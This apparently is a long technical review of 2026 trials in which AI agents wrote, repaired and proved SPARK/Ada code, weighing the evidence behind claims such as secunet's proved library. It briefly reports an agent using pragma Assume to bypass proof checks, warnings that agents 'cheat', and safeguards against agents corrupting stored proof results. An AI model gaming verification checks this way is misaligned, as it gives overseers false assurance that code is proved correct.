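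He collected what he had learned in a skill file, a set of written instructions that an agent loads before a particular kind of task. He claims that even the first draft enabled the agent to complete the Silver proof automatically. He gives no details of that run, such as whether the agent started from its original thousand lines or from the version he had already restructured and corrected. If it started from the corrected version, most of the difficult work was already done. The lessons in the file also came from this same service, so success there would not show that they help with other programs.

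AdaCore's *Digest* (2026), a customer newsletter from July, explains how skill files work. The first page states when the skill applies and points to further files, which the agent opens only when it needs them. This saves tokens, and therefore money, and the agent doesn't have to rediscover the same techniques in every session. AdaCore's *skills*, a public repository, contains files for GNATprove and several other tools.

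AdaCore's published GNATprove skill, *gnatprove*, links to separate files on running the tool, writing SPARK code and carrying out proofs. Its first page also includes practical rules. The agent should start at a low proof level and ask the user before trying level 3 or 4. It should not rerun GNATprove just to reread the output, or treat the tool's exit code as a sign that the proof is complete. It should also never run two copies at once, because they corrupt each other's results.

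The best evidence that such instructions help is still the SPARK benchmark result in which a small model succeeded only after it received a short text about array initialisation. But agents do not always follow their instructions. AdaCore's skill tells the agent to create narrow numeric types, yet Aiello describes the agent's compliance during a proof in a later trial, AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026), as "hit or miss". He had the agent tighten the types before the proof began.

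The newsletter tells customers that a model with the right instructions can raise Ada code to Silver, and it recommends Aiello's account of the drone service as an example. Most of that account describes the agent failing to reach Silver without his help. In the Ada forum thread *How to easily use AI Skills with your Ada projects*, a user named Mairk is impressed by how well models reach Silver but advises giving them a narrow task and good tests so that they don't invent things or cheat. In the same thread, Fer writes that agents left alone with GNATprove's feedback tend to run for a long time at considerable cost, and that some get badly stuck until a person intervenes.

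### A proof from 2019

The third trial began with code that was already correct. In AdaCore's *Proving Memory Operations* (2019), Quentin Ochem, now the company's chief product officer, described a small program for a device with two protected areas of memory, the stack and the heap. When the program moves the boundaries of these areas, some bytes lose their protection, and it must erase them so that other software cannot read them. It must not erase anything that stays protected. The bytes to erase are therefore

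(old stack ∪ old heap) \ (new stack ∪ new heap),

that is, everything in either old area that is in neither new one. If the old areas cover addresses 100–199 and 300–399 and the new ones cover 150–249 and 300–349, the program must erase 100–149 and 350–399.

To calculate this, Ochem wrote a library that stores a set of addresses as a sorted list of separate ranges. His estimates of the work on the library show how steeply the effort rises with the level of assurance:

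| Stage | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Code and basic tests | About 250 lines | Just under a day |
| Silver | About 50 more lines | Half a day |
| Gold, for one property: the ranges stay sorted and separate | About 150 more lines | About a day |
| Platinum, the full functional specification | Almost 1,000 lines in total | About a week and a half in total |

Ochem had little experience of proof, and for the first week he added assertions without success. He made progress when he began writing the argument as a separate program made of lemmas. A lemma in SPARK is a ghost procedure whose postcondition follows from its precondition. One lemma starts from the fact that each range in the list ends before the next one begins, and proves that each range ends before every later one begins. The solvers could not prove this automatically, because it takes a chain of steps as long as the list. The lemma's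 body loops over the ranges and uses loop invariants to extend the fact one range at a time.

### Why a correct proof stops passing

By 2026, GNATprove could no longer prove the code, although the code had not changed. Automatic solvers search for a proof using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try first. Ochem (2026) explains in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* that new versions change these heuristics, which makes many proofs easier but some harder. A solver that used to find the useful combination of facts early may now try many others first and run out of time. GNATprove then reports an unproved check, just as it would for a real error.

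Projects that keep SPARK code for decades will face this repeatedly, since they must rerun the whole proof whenever they adopt a new version of the tools. In AdaCore's later project *memcp* (2026), the automatic checks discard all stored proof results when GNATprove's version changes.

Ochem knew how to repair the proof by hand. He would run GNATprove, find the failed checks, try longer time limits, and add or adjust assertions where that was not enough. He expected this to take several days of concentrated work and had put it off for years. Instead, he gave an agent the code, the tools and his 2019 article. After a short discussion of strategy and a few general hints, the agent finished the repair in about an hour.

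The repaired proof ran at level 4 with a limit of 600 seconds per attempt, ten times that level's normal limit. Ochem then asked for a proof that was easier for the solvers, and the agent got the code to pass at level 2 with a limit of 120 seconds. A proof that needs less searching makes every later run faster, and an engineer can raise the limit again if the next change of heuristics slows a check.

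GNATprove accounted for most of the running time, and Ochem thinks running it is much cheaper than running a large model for the same time. The several days are his estimate, and nobody repaired the proof by hand for comparison. He published both sets of changes, so others can check whether the agent altered a contract or added an assumption, but he does not mention such a check in his account.

### Why repair is easier than a first proof

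An agent took an hour to repair the memory library's full functional proof, the most demanding kind. The drone service needed only Silver, a lower level, but the agent working on it failed to reach that level when working alone. The difference is largely due to what each agent had to start with.

When code is being proved for the first time, an unproved check may mean that the code is wrong, that an annotation is missing or that the solvers need help, and finding out which can take much of the time. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* recommends adding assertions along the different paths through a subprogram to find where a property fails. GNATprove had already proved every property of the memory library once, so the agent could assume that the code met its contracts and look only for a better way to guide the solvers. In the drone service, some of the failed checks came from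 real bugs, so the same assumption would have misled the agent.

The library also came with its contracts and lemmas. Ochem spent a fruitless first week in 2019 learning how to construct the argument, and the agent could use the result, both in the code and in the article that explained it. The agent could make small, local changes because GNATprove showed which steps no longer passed. But in the drone service, the agent had to choose the structure, types and contracts itself, and a poor choice in any of them could make hundreds of lines unprovable.

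Repairing an old proof therefore resembles Marmaragan's task of restoring deleted annotations, where the code was also known to be correct. Ordinary maintenance is often harder because engineers usually change the program as well as the tools. A failed check may then point to a new bug, and an agent that assumes the code is correct will spend its time trying to prove something false.

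## July 2026: agents write a proved security library

Philipp reported in July 2026 that agents at the German security company secunet had written and proved most of a 77,700-line collection of security software in SPARK, a far larger scale than AdaCore's trials. The agents worked from published standards, with no existing program to translate and no finished contracts.

The collection contains cryptographic algorithms, including post-quantum ones, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. It also has TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web connections, and IKEv2, which negotiates the keys for a virtual private network (VPN). Other parts connect to the Matrix chat network and read X.509 certificates, which tie a public key to its owner. All of it can run without an operating system.

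A person directed the agents and compared their specifications with the standards, but wrote no code or proofs. The figures were reported by secunet itself.

### From a standard to a proved function

For each part of the collection, the agent starts with a specification from the standard and writes tests. It then adds contracts, writes the body of each subprogram and runs GNATprove. The following function, which is not from the collection, performs a step of the hash function SHA-256. Under its standard, SHA-256 reads its input as 32-bit words, with the first of each word's four bytes in the highest position.

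```ada
function Word_At (Data : Bytes; Start : Natural) return Unsigned_32 is
  (Shift_Left (Unsigned_32 (Data (Start)), 24)
   or Shift_Left (Unsigned_32 (Data (Start + 1)), 16)
   or Shift_Left (Unsigned_32 (Data (Start + 2)), 8)
   or Unsigned_32 (Data (Start + 3)))
  with Pre => Start in Data'Range and then Data'Last - Start >= 3;
```

A test can come straight from the standard's rule, which requires the hexadecimal bytes 61, 62, 63 and 80 to give the word 61626380. The function's contract is a precondition that at least four bytes remain from Start onwards. With it, GNATprove can show that the function never reads past the end of the array.

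The agent has to classify each unproved check before it tries a repair. Without the precondition, for example, GNATprove would report that the array indexes might be out of bounds. Giving the solver more time would not help, because a caller could pass a position too close to the end of the array.

When the solvers cannot prove a true check, the agent tries a series of low-effort fixes before it gives them more time. The repairs to AdaCore's drone service, such as narrower types and smaller subprograms, show why this order makes sense. A longer time limit also wastes time if the check turns out to be false.

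Code that passes GNATprove goes on to further checks. Known-answer tests compare its output with published results for fixed inputs. Interoperability tests connect it to independent programs such as OpenSSL, OpenSSH and the VPN software strongSwan. Other tools look for differences in running time that could reveal a secret, and a person reviews the specification. The agent goes back to its code if an automatic test fails.

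Even the short function above needs these later checks. If the agent reversed the order of the bytes, only the test would fail, because the contract does not mention the result.

### The skill file and the change of model

The agent's skill file grew during the project. It contains proof rules and patterns for diagnosing failures, and it groups GNATprove's feedback by defect type so the agent can look up a repair that worked before. It also forbids pragma Assume, a rule added after the agent used assumptions to bypass checks.

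The project began with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp saw no real change in quality and argues that the strength of the feedback it gets limits what an agent can be trusted to establish. On this view, the prover makes the project less dependent on any one model.

The switch is weak evidence for that view because it wasn't a controlled comparison. Opus started with a skill file and a body of proved code that had grown while GPT-5.5 did the work, so it may have needed less ability to reach the same quality. Both models were also among the strongest of their time. The small model in the SPARK benchmark also had GNATprove's feedback, but it still failed without written instructions. A fairer test would give two models the same new module and skill file, and compare how much supervision each needed.

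### What GNATprove proved

The guarantees differ greatly between parts of the collection:

| Part of the collection | What the proof establishes | What it leaves to tests and review |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES and X25519 | No run-time errors, and full functional correctness | Whether the contracts match the standards, and timing |
| Parsers | No run-time errors, and some functional properties | The rest of the functional behaviour |
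| Post-quantum schemes | No run-time errors | Whether the results are correct, and timing |
| Most protocol code | No run-time errors | Whether the messages and keys are correct, and whether the protocol is secure |

AES encrypts data with a shared key, and X25519 lets two parties agree on a secret over a public connection. GNATprove showed that the code for these algorithms and the hash functions gives the result its contract defines for every permitted input. AdaCore calls this level of proof Platinum, while most of the protocol code is at Silver.

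Silver is still valuable in this kind of software. TLS servers and certificate parsers read untrusted data, and in C an attacker can often exploit a length field that makes the program access memory past the end of a buffer. Proving that no such access can happen rules out that class of attack. But the proofs did not reveal an encoding defect in FrodoKEM, one of the post-quantum schemes, which only known-answer tests exposed.

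Post-quantum code can be fully proved. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces complete Lean proofs for its Rust implementations of ML-KEM, a standard post-quantum scheme, and the hash function SHA-3. Preview builds of Windows use this code. Microsoft lists FrodoKEM among the algorithms still to come.

### Two obligations for Isabelle/HOL

The automatic solvers could not prove two of the collection's proof obligations, so these needed a proof in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle is an interactive theorem prover, in which the user supplies the argument and the tool checks it. A small core program performs every inference, so an error elsewhere in Isabelle cannot produce a false theorem.

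secunet had used this combination long before it used agents. It began writing components in SPARK in 2010, and in 2013 it built a connection between Isabelle and Why3, the platform through which GNATprove passes obligations to its solvers. Berghofer (2017), in *Development of security-critical software with Spark/Ada at secunet*, gave the reason for the connection. The solvers failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the obligations from the company's code.

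Cryptographic arithmetic shows where solvers struggle. In one of Berghofer's examples, the task is to multiply 456 by 789 and take the remainder after division by 987, without the slow division. The method, called Montgomery multiplication, takes the digits of 456 from right to left. At each digit it adds that digit times 789 to a running total, then adds whichever multiple of 987 makes the last digit zero, and drops the zero:

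- 0 + 6 × 789 + 8 × 987 = 12,630, which becomes 1,263;
- 1,263 + 5 × 789 + 6 × 987 = 11,130, which becomes 1,113;
- 1,113 + 4 × 789 + 3 × 987 = 7,230, which becomes 723.

Adding multiples of 987 never changes the remainder, and dropping three zeros divides by 1,000. The result therefore satisfies 723 × 1,000 ≡ 456 × 789 (mod 987), and both sides leave the remainder 516. Programs keep their numbers in a form that already includes the extra factor, so they don't have to convert back after every multiplication.

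Real code does the same with 32-bit words in place of decimal digits. Its contract has to describe the number that a whole array represents, which is the sum

A₀ + A₁·2³² + A₂·2⁶⁴ + …

for as many words as the array has. To prove the loop, a solver must reason about a sum of unknown length and about products of unknown numbers, both of which automatic solvers handle poorly. Berghofer defined the sum in Isabelle, where general theorems about sums and remainders were available, and used ghost functions to refer to it in the SPARK contracts.

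The two projects are not comparable, so the fall from 10% or more to two obligations is less remarkable than it seems. The older library included functional proofs about elliptic curves, while much of the new collection has only proofs of run-time safety, which produce easier obligations. The solvers have also changed. Agents may still account for part of the fall. In 2017 Berghofer listed the difficulty of creating lemmas for complex proofs as a reason to use Isabelle, and an agent can draft many lemmas and let GNATprove reject the bad ones.

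### Why 49,280 obligations is not a success rate

GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations in the collection, of which 44,241 belong to code the agents wrote. The other 5,039, about a tenth, belong to a hash map (a data structure for finding a value by its key) that a person wrote. The paper's summary gives the combined total directly after stating that AI agents wrote and verified the software.

Neither number measures how often the agents succeeded. When an agent fails to prove a subprogram, it rewrites it, and the obligations of the abandoned version disappear from the count. The final total contains only proved obligations because the loop continues until none are left unproved. Measuring a success rate would require a fixed set of tasks, a limit on attempts, and a record of the tasks that the agent abandoned or needed a person's help to complete. Cramer and McIntyre had all of this for Marmaragan,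 so their success rate of about half can't be compared with secunet's total.

The total also depends on how the code is written. The short function above has an obligation for each array access, and every call adds one for the precondition. If the agent splits a long subprogram into ten small ones, the total rises although the program does the same work. Many obligations are trivial, such as showing that a loop counter between 1 and 16 is a valid index for an array of 16 elements.

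Even the count for unchanged code can be uncertain. The Ada project adacovex (2026) publishes a log of its unproved checks, which first recorded 509 obligations, 168 of them unproved. A fresh run on the same code found 369 checks, of which 59 were unproved at GNATprove's default effort and 11 at level 4. After the project's repairs and extensions, the total was 876, all proved. Confirming a published count therefore requires the tool version, the settings and the exact code.

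### Is supervision really 20 to 40 times cheaper?

Philipp estimates that comparable verification by hand takes 20 to 40 times as long as supervising the agents. The upper figure comes from FrodoKEM, a scheme with which two parties can establish a shared key. Supervising the agent on it took six hours, compared with about six weeks of work for a junior developer. At 40 hours a week, six weeks is 240 hours, or 40 times as long. The lower figure is conservative and would still hold if the supervision had taken 12 hours or the manual work three weeks.

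A single comparison can't show how much the ratio varies between modules or people. A senior engineer who knows SPARK well might finish much sooner than a junior one. Supervising an agent may also require such an engineer, in which case an hour of supervision could cost more than an hour of the junior developer's work. Halving the ratio allows for some of this, but the factor of one half is a judgement.

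FrodoKEM is also one of the parts for which GNATprove proved only the absence of run-time errors (SPARK's Silver level). That takes less work than a full functional proof, so the ratio may not hold for AES or X25519. In Ochem's memory library, written by hand in 2019, the full functional proof took several times as long as Silver. The FrodoKEM comparison doesn't show whether agents reduce the effort by the same factor for both kinds of proof.

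Supervision time is also only part of the total time, because the agent works between the supervisor's interventions and a full proof run of the collection takes hours. If the six hours of supervision on a module were spread over a working week, the module would be ready only six times sooner, even though the supervisor's effort had fallen by a factor of 40. The time spent building the skill file should also be counted, although it is shared with later modules.

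Philipp reports 16 hours and 150 euros for three modules, an average of 50 euros and a little over five hours per module. The model fees are very small compared with six weeks of a developer's pay, so they hardly affect the comparison. It depends on people's time, especially the time they need to check specifications against the standards.

A later experiment in another language had costs of a similar order. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an agent that used Claude Fable 5 to prove much of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography, with the verifier Verus. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. People had already supplied the program, the contracts of its public functions and a trusted library of definitions, which included 48 axioms. The agent wrote the intermediate specifications and the proofs, and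 did not change the program or add an axiom.

That experiment had a human-written proof of the same code for comparison, something secunet's collection mostly lacks. The agent's proof had 48.5% as many lines as the human one and was organised quite differently. The cost again excludes the work of the people who wrote the contracts, and in secunet's project the agents wrote the contracts as well as the proofs.

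### What a user still has to trust

A SPARK proof applies to the source code, so GNATprove cannot detect a fault that a compiler bug might introduce into the machine code. Philipp acknowledges this gap. Users also have to trust GNATprove and its solvers, though many other SPARK projects rely on the same tools.

Some wrappers around the proved code are unproved, as in the curl translation, which is easy to forget when a whole library is called verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes a similar dispute over five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs answered that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, but on either side's view it is important to know which lines a proof covers.

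Timing needs separate tests because a functional proof doesn't cover how long a program runs. Suppose a program checks a secret 16-byte code by comparing one byte at a time and stopping at the first difference. It returns the right answer for every input, so GNATprove can prove it correct. But an attacker who measures the delay can learn how many leading bytes of a guess are right, and so find the code one byte at a time. To look for such leaks, secunet used TIMECOP, which reports when a branch or a memory address depends on secret data, and dudect, which times many runs and looks for statistical differences. Both tools examine only the runs they are given, so they can miss a leak on another path or another processor.

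The agent's own tests are another weak point. An agent that misreads a standard can put the same mistake into the code, the contract and the test, so that all three agree. Philipp did not audit the generated tests separately and relies on interoperability as the independent check. This check works well when the mistake affects what two programs exchange, and it caught an error in SSH key derivation. It works less well for rare inputs or error handling that an ordinary connection never reaches.

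Philipp suggests having independent agents write code and tests from the same standard and comparing the results. This idea, called N-version programming, is decades old but was usually too expensive. Agents make it cheaper, but two models trained on similar text might misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

No check in the project covers the logic of the protocols. An IKEv2 implementation could satisfy its contracts even if the message exchange let an attacker impersonate one side. Philipp proposes adding Tamarin, which analyses protocols for secrecy and authentication, as the next check in the loop.

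### Has anyone else checked it?

The repository is public, but nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the proofs or audit of the contracts. A commentary posted on Daniel Vaughan's website three days after the paper summarizes it for users of OpenAI's Codex, without rerunning the proofs. It credits the agent with all 49,280 proof obligations, including those for the human-written hash map, and concludes from the change of model that feedback matters more than the choice of model.

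A reviewer could start with what NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* require for SPARK code: the requirements, all the source and project files, the exact commands, and the recorded output and exit statuses. Rerunning GNATprove would confirm the count and show whether the proofs depend on a fast machine. A text search would then find every assumption, justification and excluded subprogram. Both steps are mostly mechanical and would take little of the reviewer's own time.

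Only a comparison of the contracts with the standards could confirm the claim of full functional correctness for the hash functions, AES and X25519, and that would take much longer. In October 2026, AdaCore announced that AI had written and proved separate versions of AES and SHA-256. Those versions start from a different formal specification, so they support the claim that agents can do such work but are not a check of secunet's contracts.

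## August to November 2026: run-time safety proved unaided, and attempts at full functional proof

In August 2026 AdaCore published an account of a personal project by Aiello, who had guided the drone translation in the spring. An agent rewrote memcp, a Python program, in SPARK. memcp is a memory for AI agents. It stores the text of past sessions, which an agent can search later from another project or machine. Aiello had used the Python version for months, so the agent again had a working program to copy.

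The rewrite took just over a week, mostly in the background of other work. The agent wrote all the code and Aiello reviewed it. GNATprove proved the result to Silver with no pragma Assume and no check justified as a false positive. On its first pass, the agent wrote and proved the parts that handle text, set up the program and respond to requests. It also converted an existing Ada JSON library into SPARK that GNATprove proves at level 2.

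Aiello concludes that agents using frontier models can now write ordinary SPARK and prove it to Silver unaided, but he also writes that the project took significant engineering and SPARK expertise. Most of his own effort went into the places where the SPARK code calls libraries written in other languages.

### Contracts that GNATprove cannot check

memcp uses SQLite, a database library written in C, and two libraries written in Rust. One answers web requests, and the other computes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and make it searchable. The SPARK code calls all three through C interfaces.

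A C function has no SPARK body to prove, so GNATprove assumes its contract is true, as it does for code with SPARK_Mode set to Off. It also makes default assumptions about anything the contract leaves out, and these can be wrong.

Aiello's example is Changes, an SQLite function that returns how many rows of the database the latest statement changed. Without the details that link it to C, the agent's declaration was roughly this:

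```ada
function Changes (Db : Address) return int
  with Import;
```

SPARK treats an ordinary function like a mathematical one, which gives the same result whenever its inputs are the same. The only input here is Db, the address of the database connection. The following lines, which are not from memcp, show how that leads to a false proof:

```ada
Old_Count := Changes (Db);
Delete_Old_Sessions (Db);
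New_Count := Changes (Db);
if New_Count /= Old_Count then
   Report (New_Count);
end if;
```

If an earlier statement changed 1 row and the deletion removes 40, Old_Count is 1 and New_Count is 40, so the program calls Report. But the address in Db has not changed, so GNATprove concludes that the two counts are equal and that Report is never called. It can then prove any check on that call. For example, it would prove a precondition that allows at most 10 rows, even though the running program violates it.

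The repair is to declare the data that SQLite keeps out of SPARK's sight. Aiello gave this hidden state the name DBMS, marked it as something that can change from outside the program, and connected the function to it:

```ada
function Changes (Db : Address) return int
  with Import, Volatile_Function,
       Global => (Input => DBMS);
```

GNATprove now accounts for the fact that the result can change with DBMS, so it no longer treats the counts from the two calls as equal. It would report the precondition of Report as unproved.

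GNATprove's warnings had pointed to gaps of this kind. The agent had also declared the procedure that closes the database without mentioning hidden state, so GNATprove warned that calling it had no effect. Closing a database does have an effect, so the warning meant that the declaration misdescribed the C code. The agent ignored 148 warnings in all. Aiello worked with it until none were left. He thinks such warnings are often the only sign that an assumption about foreign code is false.

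The proof of memcp therefore still depends on assumptions, even though the code contains no pragma Assume, because every contract on a C function is an assumption. NVIDIA's process deals with the same problem by requiring peer review of all Ada code outside SPARK that interacts with the proved part, even if another team developed it under different rules.

### Releasing what the C code allocated

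An open database connection holds memory and other resources until the program closes it. SPARK can prove that a program releases every such resource if the type representing it has the right annotations. Aiello had to explain this feature to the agent, including the annotations and the restrictions that come with them.

SPARK accepts the annotations on a private type only if the type's full definition lies outside SPARK or contains another type with the same protection. Aiello wanted the code that uses the connection to stay inside SPARK, so he put the bare C pointer in a separate small type defined outside SPARK and wrapped that in the type the rest of the program uses.

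The closing procedure has a postcondition that the pointer is empty afterwards. A few lines of C empty it, so GNATprove has to assume the postcondition too. Aiello read the C code to confirm that it holds, and his test builds check it at run time and stop if it is false. With these contracts, GNATprove proves that memcp releases all its database connections, prepared queries and embedding models. AdaCore has since added instructions on hidden state and releasing resources to its GNATprove skill file.

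### Proof on every change

Each proposed change to memcp triggers a proof of the whole program on GitHub's servers, and a single unproved check blocks the change. A full proof takes about 23 minutes there, compared with about 2 on Aiello's computer. He worried that developers who had to wait that long for every change would eventually make the proof optional.

GNATprove can store its results and reuse them. The proof then takes less than a minute if a change creates no new proof obligations, and a few minutes for most other changes. Each stored result applies to one exact logical statement, so if an edit alters the statement, GNATprove must prove the new version.

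GNATprove relies on the stored results, so a false entry would let a faulty program pass. Aiello therefore lets only the main branch and a nightly job write new entries. Other branches can only read the store, so an agent working on one can't corrupt the stored results. The nightly job deletes all the stored results and proves the program from scratch. Aiello also raised the solvers' time limit to 10 seconds to allow for slower servers.

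### Two differences that only testing found

To check that memcp does the same job as the Python program, Aiello sent every request to both during a period of daily use and compared their answers. He found two unexpected differences.

One was harmless. Both versions cut a session's headline to a length of 100, but the Python version counted characters and the SPARK version counted bytes. A long dash takes three bytes, so the SPARK version cut a headline with two of them to 96 characters.

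The other would have damaged the program's main function. The Rust library that computes embeddings padded short texts to 128 tokens by default, and the Python version did not, so the two versions gave most texts very different embeddings. The pairs scored from 0.31 for short texts to 0.9 for medium ones, where 1.0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Searches would have returned worse matches without any run-time error, and the fault lay in the settings of a library that GNATprove never analyses.

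Aiello didn't attempt a functional proof of memcp because he struggled to think of properties worth stating. One candidate is that a search limited to one project never returns text from another.

### A rover's position estimate

An attempt at Gold had failed a month earlier in AdaCore's trial with a simulated Mars rover. The rover estimates its position with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining unreliable measurements. The filter predicts the new position from wheel and gyroscope readings every 40 milliseconds and corrects the prediction with a satellite fix about twice a second.

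The agent proved the filter to Silver in about four hours. It wrote around ten lemmas, each isolating one calculation and the range of its result. The solvers could prove these calculations separately but not in the middle of a long procedure. The agent also gave the filter preconditions that limit its inputs, so the rest of the program had to guarantee those limits at every call.

Aiello then wanted GNATprove to show that the program always meets these preconditions. Up to 13 predictions can occur between satellite fixes, so the contracts had to state how far each prediction can drift and that each correction brings the estimate back far enough for another 13 predictions. The agent wrote such contracts, but neither it nor Aiello could complete the proof.

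Floating-point rounding was the main obstacle. A tool that generates test inputs found a counterexample to one lemma. In other attempts, the range that GNATprove could establish widened too quickly. For example, a range that grows by half at each step is almost 200 times as wide after 13 steps, even if the real error stays small.

Aiello gave up this proof and instead had the program check the limits at run time and return to its older control mode if a check fails. He thinks other mathematical tools suit the problem better than SPARK, so the failure reflects the choice of problem as well as the agent's ability. The attempt still shows how much harder it can be to go beyond Silver for the same code.

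### Claude and Kruskal's algorithm

In the autumn, AdaCore turned to textbook algorithms, for which the definition of a correct result is well known. On 22 October, it announced a post by Tom Bosque-Jehier about testing Claude on Kruskal's algorithm, the Gale-Shapley algorithm and sorting. Gale-Shapley pairs the members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The announcement describes the work as a test of whether generative AI can prove SPARK code and gives no success rate.

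Kruskal's algorithm finds the set of connections with the lowest total weight that links a set of points. Suppose A–B has weight 1, B–C has weight 2, A–C has weight 3 and C–D has weight 4. The algorithm goes through the connections from lowest weight to highest and adds each one unless it would close a loop. It adds A–B and B–C, skips A–C, and adds C–D, for a total weight of 7.

A full specification has to require that the chosen connections belong to the original set, contain no loop and join everything that can be joined. It must also require that no other such selection has a lower total weight, and this has to hold for every alternative. Ten points with a connection between every pair can be joined without loops in 100 million ways.

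The usual proof shows that at every step some cheapest solution contains all the connections chosen so far. If that solution lacks the next connection, adding it creates a loop. The loop must contain another connection that the algorithm has not chosen and that costs at least as much, so exchanging the two gives a solution that costs no more. To express this argument in SPARK, somebody has to represent the alternative solutions in ghost code and write lemmas about loops and exchanges, because GNATprove's solvers would not find the argument by themselves.

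People had already worked out a proof for other tools, however. Haslbeck, Lammich and Biendarra (2025), in *Kruskal's Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Forest*, proved the algorithm correct in Isabelle and derived executable code from it. *Formal Verification of Prim's Algorithm in SPARK* (2023) describes a human-led project to verify Prim's algorithm, which solves the same problem. A model may have learned from such work, so success on Kruskal's algorithm would be better evidence that it can adapt a known proof to SPARK than that it can invent one.

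### AES and SHA-256 from a formal specification

AdaCore's boldest claim is that AI wrote AES, SHA-256 and HMAC in SPARK and proved them to Platinum "with no human guidance". The claim comes from a post of 28 October, as described in AdaCore's *Content by M. Anthony Aiello*. HMAC combines a hash function with a secret key so that the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered a message. The description does not name the model or give the time and cost.

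The work started from specifications that AdaCore attributes to the US National Security Agency (NSA). They are written in Cryptol, which Galois' *Empowering the Experts* describes as a language designed for the NSA to specify cryptographic algorithms. Engineers can run a Cryptol specification like a program. Philipp's agents had instead derived their contracts from standards written largely in prose.

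GNATprove does not read Cryptol, so the specification must be translated into SPARK contracts and ghost functions before it can be used in the proof. If no person guided the work, the agent presumably did this translation too, and could have made the same mistake in both the contracts and the code.

One of the small functions in SHA-256 shows how such a mistake could arise. In Cryptol its formula is

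(x >>> 7) ^ (x >>> 18) ^ (x >> 3).

Three arrows rotate the bits to the right, so those that drop off the end return at the other side. Two arrows shift the bits, and those that drop off are lost. In Java, however, three arrows also mean a shift. A correct SPARK version is

```ada
function Small_Sigma_0 (X : Unsigned_32) return Unsigned_32 is
  (Rotate_Right (X, 7) xor Rotate_Right (X, 18)
   xor Shift_Right (X, 3))
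  with Ghost;
```

For an input of 1, the result is 33,570,816. If the agent wrote a rotation instead of the last shift, the result would be 570,441,728. If it made the same mistake in the executable code, GNATprove would still prove that the code fully meets its specification.

A known-answer test would expose this error at once, because SHA-256 uses the function throughout its calculation. A reviewer could also run the Cryptol specification and the SPARK code on the same inputs, or compare the two texts side by side. AdaCore's description does not mention anyone doing either. The risk is modest for such widely tested algorithms, but Platinum alone does not establish that the code agrees with the NSA's specification. Microsoft's Lean proofs leave a similar gap, because somebody still has to compare the Lean version of each standard with the original.

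AES, SHA-256 and HMAC also suit full proof because their specifications describe a calculation step by step. The code can follow the same steps, and the main loop invariant can state that the code and the specification have the same values after each round. This does not work for Kruskal's algorithm, because its specification requires that no other selection of edges has a lower total weight, which does not describe the steps for finding the selection.

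Models may also have seen the algorithms in SPARK before. Componolit's *libsparkcrypto* contains all three, and *SPARKNaCl* added SHA-256 and HMAC in 2022. b-erdem's smaller public library, *hmac_ada*, has 175 checks for the same two algorithms, all proved at level 2 without assumptions. These libraries show how to write the code so that GNATprove accepts it, but none supplies a ready-made proof against Cryptol.

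### The Burrows-Wheeler transform

Two days later, SPARK developer Johannes Kanig published a post. According to AdaCore's *Content by Johannes Kanig*, AI proved the full functional correctness of two versions of the Burrows-Wheeler transform, which makes text easier to compress by rearranging it so that identical letters tend to end up next to each other.

Bannai, Köppl and Lipták define the classical version as the string formed by sorting all rotations of the text alphabetically and taking the last letter of each. The sorted rotations of "banana" are abanan, anaban, ananab, banana, nabana and nanaba, so the result is "nnbaaa". Every rotation of "banana" gives the same result, so a program must also store which rotation it started from to recover the original.

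The bijective version doesn't need that extra number, because every text has a different result. It first splits the text into pieces, each of which comes alphabetically before all its other rotations. For "banana" the pieces are b, an, an and a. It then sorts the rotations of all the pieces as if each repeated forever, which gives a, an, an, b, na, na, and takes the last letters, "annbaa".

For full correctness, the contract for either version must require that decoding an encoded text returns the original and that the output matches the one defined by the sorted rotations. The first requirement is not enough alone, because a program that copies the text in both directions also satisfies it. The proof therefore has to cover the sorting, the splitting into pieces and the less obvious argument that decoding works. Proving this is more demanding than proving SHA-256 again, especially for the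 bijective version. For the classical version, an Isabelle proof of both encoding and decoding was already public.

In its description, AdaCore credits AI with the proof but does not identify the model or say who wrote the specification. A SPARK developer's involvement would matter, because choosing a suitable way to state the property is part of the difficult work. On 12 November, after the three trials, AdaCore published a post by Hermeling, who had run the curl translation, on how formal methods keep people accountable for software that AI helps to write. The post discusses the general approach and reports no new trial.

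### Results from outside AdaCore

A 2026 thread on the Ada forum, *Fourteen proven cores*, describes SPARK code written by an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters running on a local computer. A "core" is a package small enough to prove in a single sitting. Four of the cores reproduce how dpkg, the package manager of Debian Linux, orders version numbers, such as treating 1.10 as newer than 1.9. One of these four passed on the first attempt, two took two rounds each and one took three.

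The poster acknowledges gaps in the contracts. One function should measure the length of a run of characters, but its contract specifies only the result for the zero case and an upper limit. The proofs show that a fairly small model can write provable SPARK in small pieces, but they establish less about correctness than the function names suggest.

*Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, an essay in which Claude Code writes SPARK code to compute powers quickly, proposes a division of labour to close such gaps. A person comments on the specification until it matches what they intended, while the model uses the prover's messages to bring the code closer to the specification. The person still has to understand the contracts, but no longer has to check every line of code against them.

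Outside SPARK, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code on a benchmark in Lean. The agent proved implementations against known correct specifications for 87.5% of the problems. When it carried out the whole process of writing and proving a program, it succeeded on 98.1% of the problems whose premises did not contradict each other. The two rates don't cover exactly the same problems, but both are much higher than the 17.9% that the best single model had reached a year earlier on a different set of problems, the Lean tasks of *A benchmark for vericoding*.

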